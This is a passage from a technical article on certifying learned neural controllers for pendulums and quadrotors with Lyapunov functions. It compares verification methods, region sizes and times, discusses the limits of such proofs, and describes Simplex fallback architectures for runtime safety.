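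Straight-line bounds also keep track of how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the verifier has to show that V falls in the one-dimensional system when x is between 0.4 and 0.79. If it bounds the two values of V separately, it finds that V is at least 0.4 before the step and at most 0.78 after it. These bounds allow a fall as low as −0.38, so they don't prove that V falls. Repeatedly halving the range completes the proof, but it takes seven pieces, with the smallest near 0.79. If the verifier instead writes the fall as x − (2x − 0.8) = 0.8 − x, it can show without any splitting that V falls by at least 0.01 everywhere in the range.

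After a successful proof, Yang and colleagues raise ρ until verification fails, then narrow down the largest value that works.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier's calculation during training. The training data are small boxes of states that together cover B, rather than single states. For each box, training tries to reduce a guaranteed upper bound on the violation anywhere inside it. If the bound stays above zero, the algorithm splits the box. The final proof can then start from these boxes rather than from all of B.

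### Region sizes and verification times

The table compares the two methods. The strong motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while the weak one can exert only 1.02 times that torque. Region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System | Numbers in the state | Yang: time | Yang: region | Shi: time | Shi: region |
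|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.23 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.39 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the rows with limited sensors, a second network estimates the state, and its estimation error counts as part of the state. The proof therefore covers a set of starting positions and speeds together with a set of initial estimation errors. The lidar quadrotor's state omits horizontal position and speed, leaving four physical variables and four errors.

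Shi and colleagues' region fills 88% of the box for the pendulum with the strong motor, but only about 1% of the box for the quadrotor. Volumes exaggerate differences when the state has many dimensions. For example, the certified region for the lidar quadrotor grew 164-fold in volume, which is equivalent to widening it about 1.9 times in each of eight dimensions.

The times in the table also exclude training. Shi and colleagues' method trained faster than the older one on the pendulum with a strong motor (1.7 minutes against 8.4), but much more slowly on the quadrotor, with or without lidar. For the quadrotor without lidar, training and verification together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 hours for the older method. With lidar, they took 2.8 hours, compared with 9 hours for the older method.

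Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, obtained much larger regions. They trained on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region and enlarged the box as trajectories reached new states. They worked with continuous-time versions of the systems. For the pendulum with a strong motor, they certified an average region of 2,947, against 488 in their own runs of Shi and colleagues' method. With the weak motor, their method also succeeded more often, in all five training runs, compared with three of five for Yang and colleagues' method and two of five for Shi and colleagues'.

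Their region for the planar quadrotor is about 150,000 times as large as the previous best, or about seven times as wide in each direction. A strong gradient search found no start in it from which the quadrotor fails to settle, but they did not prove that none exists. They proved only that trajectories starting in a smaller set never leave that set, which took the verifier 58 hours.

For a 3D quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, longer searches often still found counterexamples to the Lyapunov condition, but more than a million simulated trajectories from the region all settled at the target. If the starts were independent random draws, the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't rule out a small cluster of failing starts.

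### What the proofs do not cover

The certificate holds for the equations given to the verifier, and a real machine never follows them exactly. Suppose the real one-dimensional system multiplies x by 2.1 rather than 2. When |x| is above 0.4, the policy now changes |x| to 2.1|x| − 0.8, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is below 0.727. The policy therefore fails from starts between 0.727 and 0.8, even though they are in the certified set.

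A designer can build in a margin for this. Proving the condition with κ = 0.1 would have certified only starts up to 0.727, and those below that limit remain safe despite the error. The designer can also include disturbances in the proof. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for wind on a planar quadrotor, but it assumes the wind changes the horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003. If the units are metres per second squared, that is about one three-thousandth of gravity.

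Simplifying the equations for the verifier adds another possible mismatch. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof then covers the approximation, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original equations until someone bounds the approximation error.

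Mistakes in the set-up can also invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found one in earlier code for PVTOL, a model of a vertical take-off aircraft whose state also has six numbers. The code was meant to skip only states in which all six numbers were between −0.1 and 0.1, but it skipped every state in which any of them was. If each number ranges from −1 to 1, this skips 47% of the states instead of one in a million. After the original researchers fixed the code, their training no longer succeeded on PVTOL.

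A correct certificate can cover far less than the true region of attraction. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the lidar quadrotor reached its target height from most states in the box, yet the certified region fills less than 0.001% of the box. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a similar gap for a controller that holds up an iron ball. V also falls at states outside the certified region, which the paper takes as a sign that the true region is larger. That is plausible, although a trajectory from such a state could still reach a state where V rises. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) recovers some of the missing region by enlarging the certified set step by step after training, without changing the networks.

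Dimension is the hardest limit to get around. Dividing each state variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for a pendulum, a million for a planar quadrotor and a trillion for a quadrotor in three dimensions. Branch-and-bound needs fewer boxes because it splits only where it has to, but the count for Shi and colleagues' verifier still rose from 12 for the pendulum with a strong motor to 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit for exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions at six to twelve state variables, which is far too few for a robot arm that works from camera images.

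Other kinds of certificate may scale differently. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds and proved that it is contracting throughout a region, which roughly means that nearby trajectories draw closer together. Some simulated trajectories left the region. The controller brought them back, but the proof didn't cover the time they spent outside it.

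### When a start falls outside the certified set

With a certificate, the system can check before each episode whether its starting state is in the certified set. It measures the state, calculates V, and confirms that the state lies in the box and that V is below ρ. This takes a fraction of a second, even if the proof took hours.

The check can be wrong if the state is measured inaccurately. For the lidar quadrotor, V depends on the state-estimation error, which the system cannot observe, so the designer has to know in advance how large that error could be. The check also doesn't account for quantities outside the state, such as mass. Shi and colleagues certified a 0.15 kg pendulum, and the certificate doesn't apply to a heavier one that starts at the same angle and speed. A proof could cover a range of masses, but the verifier would then have to split that range as well as the state space.

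If a start fails the check, the simplest response is not to start, as with the HOPE parking system, which kept the car stationary until it had found a complete path. This works only if waiting is safe, which is not the case for a quadrotor that is already falling and needs some controller to act.

A backup controller with a larger certified set can take over in that case. In the one-dimensional system, the full-force policy can serve as a backup to the policy that fails from 0.8. From 0.9, the backup brings x to 0.8 and then 0.6, where the main policy can safely take control. From 1.05, neither policy can succeed. The backup here is the better controller, but a real backup usually gives up some performance for safety.

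Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no guarantees, a fallback controller that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches between them. The learned controller is the high-performance one, and it usually has no certificate. It runs while the system is within the fallback's certified region, and the module switches to the fallback before the system leaves that region. Neither controller guarantees safety from a start outside it.

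Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a version with several fallback controllers on path tracking for mobile robots. While the robot is running, their system computes the fallbacks' safe regions for the current conditions, and it can switch between fallbacks. The high-performance controller had learned by imitation. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. This is relevant to unusual starts because a fault can leave a robot in a state that its controller never trained on. But the test didn't vary the starts directly, and a start outside every fallback's region would remain unprotected.

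Jäger and colleagues note that how freely the learned controller can act depends on how closely the fallback's certified region matches its true safe region. If the certificate covers only a small part of the true region, the fallback will take over in many situations that the learned controller could have handled.

Checks during operation can sometimes replace a certificate worked out in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, so that even the backup controller can be an unverified neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one way to do this, which is to simulate the backup from the current state and store its most recent safe trajectory. If the main controller's next command would lead to a state without a safe backup trajectory, the system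 follows the stored one. In Mehmood and colleagues' case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this kind of architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. At the start of an episode there is no stored trajectory, so the starting state itself must have a safe backup trajectory.

The designer also has to decide when the backup should return control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural controller and retrain it during operation after it has proposed an unsafe action. Because retraining changes the neural controller, a certificate for the old one no longer applies, but a guarantee based on the backup still holds.
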